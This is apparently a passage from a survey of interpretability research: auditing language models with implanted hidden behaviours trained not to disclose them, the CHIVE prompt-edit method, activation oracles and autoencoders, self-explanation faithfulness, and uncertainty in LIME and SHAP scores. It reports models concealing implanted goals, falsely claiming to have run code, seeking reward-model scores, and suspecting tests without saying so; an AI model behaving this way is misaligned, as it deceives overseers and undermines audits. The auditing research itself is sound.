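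Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter test, which they registered in advance. A model had to show its implanted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original model's rate also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed, including the anti-regulation and animal welfare models. The six that failed included the models for flattery, deferring to users and favouring Russia.

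This result does not show that nearly half of the 56 Llama models are defective, because Kane and colleagues screened only versions of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, that were trained with conversations and the stronger training not to disclose. A model can also fail the second criterion because the original model already behaves the same way, which is plausible for flattery. The behaviour is then present, but an agent that finds it has not found anything the researchers implanted. The 56 Llama models need the same test before anyone can tell how many of the agent's apparent failures were real.

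The screening was preparation for a different kind of audit, in which Kane and colleagues train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and see how readily the model learns it. All seven AuditBench models learned a behaviour related to their own more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had implanted, one Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. Training 5% of the parameters brought that behaviour to 64% of the level it reached after full training, while two unrelated behaviours stayed at zero. However, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it, much as the engineer in the X-ray study had to think of the hospital tag.

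Training can also implant behaviours that nobody intended. While checking transcripts from an earlier version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. They traced this to an error in the data for the stronger training, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst case, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Three of the retrained models kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic.

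### The same behaviour, trained in differently

Even a model that reliably shows its implanted behaviour may be a poor test if the training makes the behaviour unusually easy or hard to read from the activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They implanted each in two small language models using seven training methods, making 61 models in total. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Differences in how well tools detected the behaviour would then come mostly from something other than its strength.

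The differences were large, and no simple ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so chance variation in training probably does not explain the differences. Changing the source of the data for the submarine behaviour did affect the results. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 more models to imitate the outputs of models with the behaviours. Activation oracles led to the right answer for these imitators 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the models trained directly, although the two kinds showed the behaviours at similar rates.

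The main tests also gave the tools an advantage by comparing each model's activations with those of a version without the behaviour. Tools did better with this comparison than without it where the researchers could measure the difference reliably. An auditor of a new model often has no such version to compare against, just as the engineer had no clean X-ray classifier.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. One of these models gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. An auditor learns nothing from asking such a model, but the cause is damage from training rather than concealment. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method,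 the models recovered much of their general ability. Results from the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most.

The relationship was less consistent in the 163 medical models that Wang and colleagues then audited. Each had a planted bias about a patient's race, gender or age, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. Among the models with the race bias, an activation-reading tool recovered more about the bias from those with better medical accuracy. Among those with the gender bias, it recovered less from the models that had kept more of their chat quality. All three internal tools helped the auditing agent with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the agent's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The correlations with accuracy and chat quality don't establish that the damage itself changed what the tools could find.

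These findings affect how to interpret AuditBench's most favourable result for internal tools, which came only from document-trained models. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on documents about cakes left traces of the subject in its activations even when it read unrelated text. The tools may therefore have been detecting a side effect of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of their training methods best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden behaviour.

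Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks implant each behaviour in several ways, match how strongly the models show it, and report that strength. Wang and colleagues would also check that each model still chats and reasons like the original. Both steps would make comparisons between tools fairer, but a tool that passes such a benchmark could still fail on behaviours that nobody implanted.

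## Checking explanations of language models by editing the prompt

When nobody implanted a behaviour in a model, there is no known correct explanation to check against. Researchers can still edit the prompt and run the model again, and a good explanation should let someone predict the result. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then tries to infer the model's output for other inputs. The explanation is general if it allows such inferences for many inputs, and precise if the inferences are correct.

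The new inputs have to stay close to the original one. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this explanation doesn't cover whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what it believes about dollar bills. People can also predict many of a model's answers without an explanation, so tests such as the one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) collect each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and measure the improvement.

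### Finding odd behaviours and their causes

Most earlier tests of this kind planted a known hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method that starts from behaviours nobody planned.

CHIVE first runs a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags anything unexpected and writes a yes/no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and compares how often the behaviour occurs. The question stays the same throughout, so the rates are comparable. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

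In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the values 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed it is between 2 and 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. The agent's other edits narrowed down the cause.

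| Version of the code | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| `a` and `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| `a` and `b` | 3% |

Gemma seems to have relied on what the two names together suggest, even when a comment explained what the code did. Other causes were harder to guess. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed funny.

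The researchers use the measured results of the edits as ground truth, rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete. Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and the researchers discard anything in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, an edit that has no effect will rarely seem to move the rate by more than about 25 points, so few of the true claims can be due to chance. The false claims are plausible because they concern edits that the agent chose to try.

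The researchers also dropped claims with a vague mechanism, claims that a second agent could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. These filters and the balancing of true and false claims reduced the 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294.

### How the three activation-reading tools work

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that other work had found useful for auditing. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

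$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction from the dictionary, and nearly all the strengths $a_i$ are zero. The tool reports the labels of the 15 strongest directions at each position in the text that the user selects, so it cannot report anything missing from its dictionary.

A natural-language autoencoder has no fixed dictionary. Its training reduces the average gap between an activation $h$ and $\hat{h}(z)$, the version rebuilt from the description $z$, measured as

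$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the describing and rebuilding copies of the model on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without them the describing copy produced nonsense. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions still contained many false statements about the input text, and further training did not reduce the rate. Statements were more often true when they described broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring positions.

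An activation oracle answers questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after an activation. To insert an activation $v$ into the oracle's own prompt, they add it to the activation $h$ of a placeholder symbol, scaled to the same length:

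$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle's answers are often wrong, and it isn't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may reveal nothing beyond the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on invented biographies and giving the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so it can recover some information that isn't in the text.

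### No improvement over reading the transcript

In the CHIVE test, a predictor model reads a conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It either works from the transcript alone or can make up to five calls to one of the tools. The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors. Each score is the chance that a random true claim received a higher probability than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

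| Predictor | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. All four authors had worked on activation oracles and three of them on natural-language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result. They tried to overturn it by varying the number of tool calls and text positions, and by having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. None of this produced an improvement.

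Each tool led Opus, the predictor, to change its yes/no verdict on 8% to 16% of the claims, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions helped Opus in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma called some decompiled code a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The descriptions repeated that idea at every position and never mentioned decompilers, so Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would give the same account without the surrounding decompiler output. In another, a user asked what goals streamers on the site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that name, and Gemma had copied it from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions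 kept mentioning famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned towards the right answer with the transcript alone.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a judge model looked for any description stating that one caused the other, and found one for only three claims (0.6%). Including the descriptions at every position in the text, not just those Opus had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

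### Why implanted behaviours were easier

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. The secret word appeared nowhere in the conversation, so anything in the activations without a source in the text was a strong clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar success with the 2025 auditing game's model, which secretly seeks high scores from its reward model. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions linked this to known biases of reward models. But the benefit can disappear even on implanted behaviours, as AuditBench found with its hardest models.

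In the case of Gemma's coding mistake, anyone can see the words `max` and `min` in the script, so a description that mentions them adds nothing. The predictor needs to know that these names, and not the rest of the script, cause the error. The researchers suggest that activations may not contain this information, in which case a tool would have to examine the network's weights or trace its calculations. Activations might also contain the information but current tools fail to extract it, or the predictor might need better instructions for using those tools.

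The test supports only limited conclusions because the predictor could read activations but not change anything. Letting it change the prompt would have given it the answer, and letting it change the activations would nearly have done so. This restriction rules out the kind of check that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on the rabbit rhyme. It also leaves the highest possible score unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

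The second limit is that nobody needs a tool for questions they can settle by editing the prompt. The researchers use these questions as a stand-in for ones that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They argue that failure on the stand-in questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable for questions about what caused a behaviour, but less convincing for questions about what a model has represented without saying so, where a tool only has to detect that something is present.

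### Tools for generating hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their autoencoders mainly to generate hypotheses, which should then be checked by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one Russian case, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect faulty training data, then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

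*Would this change your answer?* questions whether the tool was necessary. It describes an experiment in which two older Claude models were told about this behaviour and three others from the same paper, but not their causes, and were asked for five guesses each time. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour and model. The paper concludes that plausible guesses are easy to produce and that choosing between them is harder. However, the experiment covered only four behaviours, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

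Guessing from a description also requires someone to have noticed the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, the tool flagged more than 5% of the conversations. On seven of those ten sets, the model never voiced suspicion in its own text. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, the share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same. *Would this change your answer?* points out that an auditor would probably have thought of this possibility without the tool. The tool may still show where it applies.

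### What a model's own explanation adds

A language model's own explanation is much easier to get than one from any of these tools. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of these explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people can't generally trust them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to the usual tests, which delete words from the prompt and compare the outputs. Even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate, so a changed answer is hard to interpret.

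Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial deletions by using pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

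$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, with five models as predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with average gains from 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

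Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

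Much of the gain depends little on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families, explanations from other families produced about nine-tenths of the gain. They may help just by stating the considerations that most capable models would use.

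The predictors were also language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well, in one subject area, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

The benefit disappeared on the odd behaviours that CHIVE collects. Five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8, did no better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the transcript alone. Yes/no judgements about patients or employees depend on a few listed features, and a model can name the important ones, but its reasoning may not mention the cause of an unexpected mistake in a long conversation. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show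 to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE produces thousands of edits with known results, which researchers can also use as training data. The model is given one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and learns to answer yes or no. The training used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had carried out the investigations that produced its own training data, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger model.

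Earlier training of this kind had mostly used planted hints, and success with hints may not generalize. *Would this change your answer?* cites Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), whose method gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. Training on CHIVE's varied claims generalized better. On new investigations, including some from a type of simulated conversation absent from the training data, both Qwen models came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts.

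They also improved on planted hints, which were not in their training. In one test, users asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The table shows how often each model answered that removing the opinion would change the verdict.

| Who answers | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% |
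| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

The smaller model initially answered "yes" every time but later distinguished most cases correctly. The larger model still answered "no" in most cases where the influence was real.

A prediction about an edit is useful only if someone has already thought of that edit. The models were therefore also trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. The larger model got better at recognising when a hint had affected it, but the smaller one did not. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

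Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so the explanations it learned may no longer be accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that models can adjust their explanations to match these changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations collected before training to state how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, and used a penalty to keep its other behaviour close to the original. Some behaviour still changed, and where the old explanation no longer fitted, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new one.

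Guo and colleagues then taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining them. The model still correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers in 90.5% of cases. If this holds more widely, developers could train a model just once to explain itself, and its explanations would stay accurate after later training. So far the evidence comes from models that each learned a single task with a single kind of cue.

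### Whether models have special access to themselves

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may be using information about its internal state that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. Or it may just have learned from examples how it tends to behave. To test this, researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

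*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model has an advantage in describing its own features. Several models were trained to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored Llama's descriptions of its own features at 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74 for a Llama model nearly nine times as large. But an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B and a version tuned to follow instructions both scored 77, so the advantage seems to depend on having similar internals to the model being described.

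The CHIVE paper found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. After training on claims about themselves and about each other, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same pair of models when the task involved planted hints. The CHIVE paper suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on varied tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models were no better at judging the randomness setting used to generate their own text than the setting used for other models' text.

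The small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations may not conflict with this. Their outside explainers had never studied the model they were explaining, whereas those in the CHIVE test had learned from nearly 24,000 examples of their target model's behaviour. A model might explain itself slightly better than an outsider without such examples because the same training shaped both its answers and its explanations, but enough examples might close that gap. In that case, an auditor who doubts a model's honesty could train a second model on the first one's behaviour and use the second model's explanations instead.

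## Error ranges on importance scores

Most LIME and SHAP charts don't show how reliable their scores are. LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works with any model) both estimate their scores from random samples, so each score has a sampling error, as an opinion poll does. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of the two methods that calculate this error so that it can be displayed beside the score.

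### Why the scores change between runs

In the earlier loan example, income adds 0.15 when debt is unknown and 0.30 when debt is known. LIME fits a single coefficient to both effects. If a run draws more copies with debt switched on, the coefficient moves towards 0.30, and if it draws more with debt switched off, it moves towards 0.15. If income always added the same amount, every run would give the same coefficient.

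LIME's random sampling affects the importance scores most where a linear model fits badly. Slack and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times on two artificial functions. The scores varied more on the curved function than on the straight one, and more with 25 perturbed copies of the input than with 250.

KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to altered copies, but it weights them differently. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

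$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The coefficients would be exact Shapley values if the software used these weights and every possible group of features. In practice, it uses a random sample of the groups and fills in the missing features from a background sample of other applicants, so its scores vary too.

### From a regression to a credible interval

Both methods choose the scores $\phi$ that minimise

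$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - \phi^{T} z\bigr]^2$$

Each altered copy $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are switched on. The model's output for that copy is $f(z)$, and the copy's weight is $\pi_x(z)$, which in LIME measures how close the copy is to the original input. This calculation returns one number per feature, without an error range.

To get a range, Slack and colleagues add an assumption about the gap $\varepsilon$ between the model's output and the linear prediction:

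$$f(z) = \phi^{T} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by the weight, which allows larger gaps for copies further from the original. The value of $\sigma^2$, which sets the overall size of the gaps, is unknown.

A Bayesian calculation also needs priors, which describe what is plausible before any copies have been tried:

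$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

The first prior centres every score on zero and pulls the estimates slightly towards it. The second describes the likely size of the gaps. Slack and colleagues set $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to one millionth, so the second prior has almost no influence.

Combining the priors with the model's outputs gives the posterior, the distribution of the scores after the copies have been tried:

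$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, Y \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat{\phi}, \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^{T}\Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat{\phi} = V Z^{T}\Pi Y$$

Here each row of $Z$ is one copy, $Y$ lists the model's outputs, and $\Pi$ contains the weights. The central estimate $\hat{\phi}$ is the score that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would give for the same copies. The matrix $V$ shrinks as the number of copies grows. Since $\sigma^2$ also has a posterior, the software repeatedly draws a value of $\sigma^2$ and then a set of scores, without running the model again. The middle 95% of the draws for income form its 95% credible interval.

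In an example from the COMPAS rearrest data, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature clearly mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the feature recording whether the defendant was female mattered most. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory scores for the two sample sizes, with no warning that the scores from 100 copies were unreliable.

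The gap $\varepsilon$ also has a posterior, which Slack and colleagues report separately as a measure of how well the linear model fits. They use the height of this distribution at zero, which is greater when the gaps are small. As the number of copies grows without limit, the intervals on the scores shrink to zero, but the gaps remain. In the loan example, the best linear model misses each of the four outputs by 0.0375, however often LIME samples them. A chart that shows only the intervals can therefore look very precise even when the linear model fits poorly.

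The normal distribution is only a convenient assumption. The model returns the same output every time it gets the same copy, so the gaps come from its curves and interactions rather than random noise. Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and counting how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. Across 13 sets of tabular data and images, the 95% intervals contained that score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow on both tabular datasets. This test shows that the intervals predict the scores that more sampling would give, but not that those scores are faithful to the model.

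### How many more copies a user needs

The same theory estimates how many copies a given precision requires. If each feature is on in half the copies, then after $N$ copies the variance of a score is roughly

$$\frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}N}$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared gap, weighted by closeness, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average closeness. The 4 appears because a feature that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter. Suppose the user has already tried $S$ copies and wants a precision of $W$. The number of further copies is

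$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/c)^2} - S$$

with $c = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 200 starting copies, a squared error of 0.2, an average closeness of 0.5 and a $W$ of 0.1, this gives

$$G = \frac{4 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times (0.1/1.96)^2} - 200 \approx 415$$

Halving $W$ to 0.05 quadruples the total, from about 615 to about 2,459, so the user needs about 2,259 more copies.

The paper describes $W$ as the width of the interval, but in the derivation it is half the width, because a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the score. A user who wants an interval 0.1 wide from end to end therefore needs the 2,259 copies. With 415, the interval would be about 0.2 wide.

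A squared error of 0.2 is also very large for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If it were 0.02, the 200 starting copies would be enough for a $W$ of 0.1, and a $W$ of 0.05 would need only about 46 more. The number of copies needed varies as much in practice. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the formula gave between 200 and 5,000 copies at the lowest level of certainty tested, and up to 20,000 at higher levels. A fixed default number of copies will waste time on some images and give unreliable scores for others.

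### More stable scores and a test with hidden pixels

Slack and colleagues also use the uncertainty to choose which copies to try. After a small first batch, the software generates candidates and favours those whose outputs the linear model predicts with least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, this method needed about 300 runs of the model being explained to get within a set distance of the scores from 10,000 copies, while random sampling needed more than 450.

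With this sampling, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than the originals, meaning their scores changed less between slightly different inputs. The improvement was significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German credit data. BayesLIME and LIME give the same central scores for the same copies, so the improvement probably comes from choosing better copies rather than from adding intervals to the scores.

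The paper's user study involved 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. For each of 15 images of digits, the team produced several explanations using different numbers of copies. They picked the best LIME explanation by a standard measure of fit and the best BayesLIME explanation by its error term. They then hid the parts of the image that each explanation ranked highest and asked participants to name the digit. Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME's choices were hidden and 25.7% of the time when LIME's were hidden, which suggests that BayesLIME had picked out more informative parts.

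The task compared two ways for software to choose an explanation and didn't include credible intervals, so it doesn't show whether people can use them. It is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because hiding the strokes that people need to recognise a 4 doesn't show that the network relied on those strokes.

### What the interval leaves out

A BayesSHAP interval covers the random choice of altered copies but treats everything else as fixed, including the background sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much that sample can affect explanations in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept a trained model fixed and explained the same predictions five times, each time with a different background sample of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP tutorials. In one example, a model confidently refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. The main reasons are credit amount, existing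 credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about which feature was most important in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control KernelSHAP's sampling of feature groups, so some of the variation may come from that sampling rather than from the background rows.

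The scores usually moved very little. On the usual measure of distance between two sets of scores, almost no pair of runs differed by more than a reference level based on randomly generated scores. But when several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them, and people mostly look at the order. The ranking could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

This variation can be reduced by replacing the background sample with a weighted set of typical cases, chosen by a clustering method called K-means. The runs then agree much more closely, but the scores mean something different, because a SHAP score is always relative to its background. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with explanations that used all the training data as background. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than a reference level in 89%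 of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random samples. Narrow error ranges would still have made the K-means explanations look better.

A BayesSHAP interval also doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the developer retrained the model. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than resampling the background did on their small datasets, and less on their large ones. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolates the effect of retraining, noting that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression model, so any differences between its SHAP explanations of these models come from differences between the trained models. An interval for sampling error would have zero width in this case, even if an equally accurate model would give different scores.

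Some errors come from fixed choices in the method. A black baseline, for example, biases scores against dark pixels, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns of similar biases with any constant baseline. Rerunning the method with the same baseline repeats the error. Sarpong and Commey treat choices like the baseline and the way of altering inputs as defining what a score measures.

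A precise score can be irrelevant to the user's question. The loan applicant couldn't learn from her income score what a pay rise would do, even if the score's margin of error were only 0.001. Slack and colleagues also expect their versions of LIME and SHAP to be vulnerable, like the originals, to models designed to fool such methods.

### Newer methods that cover more

The most direct way to include retraining and background sampling in the error range is to repeat both and report how much the scores vary, as Hwang and colleagues recommend. But explaining 9,000 predictions a single time took them about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

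Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, approximate retraining by adding small random changes to a model's weights. If each change has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the explanation $e$ is roughly

$$\text{Var}(e) \approx \sigma^2 J J^{T}$$

where $J$ records how quickly each score changes with each weight. The formula closely matched simulations when they changed the weights of the final layer. The same approach works for noise in the input, but it failed for several gradient-based methods on images of digits, whose explanations varied a great deal however small the noise was. LIME and KernelSHAP also keep a minimum level of variation, which comes from their own sampling. Changing only the final layer is a limited substitute for retraining, which can change every layer.

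For decision trees, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines how the scores would change if each leaf, or end point, of the tree had contained a few more training cases of unknown class. Suppose 6 of the 10 borrowers in a leaf defaulted. With two more borrowers, the default rate could be from 6/12 to 8/12, or 50% to 67%. In a leaf with 600 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, it would stay within about 0.1 percentage points of 60%. The method turns these ranges into ranges for the SHAP scores, which show which explanations depend on few training cases. However, it keeps the tree's structure fixed, and retraining might change that too.

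Conformal methods take another approach, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. They hold back part of the data, see how widely a quantity varies there, and set limits that should contain it for a new case from the same source with a chosen probability. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, apply this to whole types of data, such as a patient's scans or genetic data. They work as follows:

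1. Train a separate predictor on half the data for every combination of data types.
2. For each case in the other half, calculate how much each data type reduces the prediction error, using the Shapley formula.
3. Estimate the upper and lower limits of these values as a function of the case's features, and apply them to the new case.

Earlier conformal intervals for Shapley values guaranteed coverage only on average over all cases. The new intervals adapt to each case, but their guarantee is somewhat weaker because the method smooths its estimates.

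Chandy and colleagues want to capture uncertainty from both the training data and the fitted model, but their procedure trains each predictor only once. The intervals therefore show how a data type's usefulness varies between cases, not how the scores would change after retraining. The number of predictors also doubles with each additional data type, so the method is impractical for a long list of separate features. Three data types need eight predictors, including one that uses no data.

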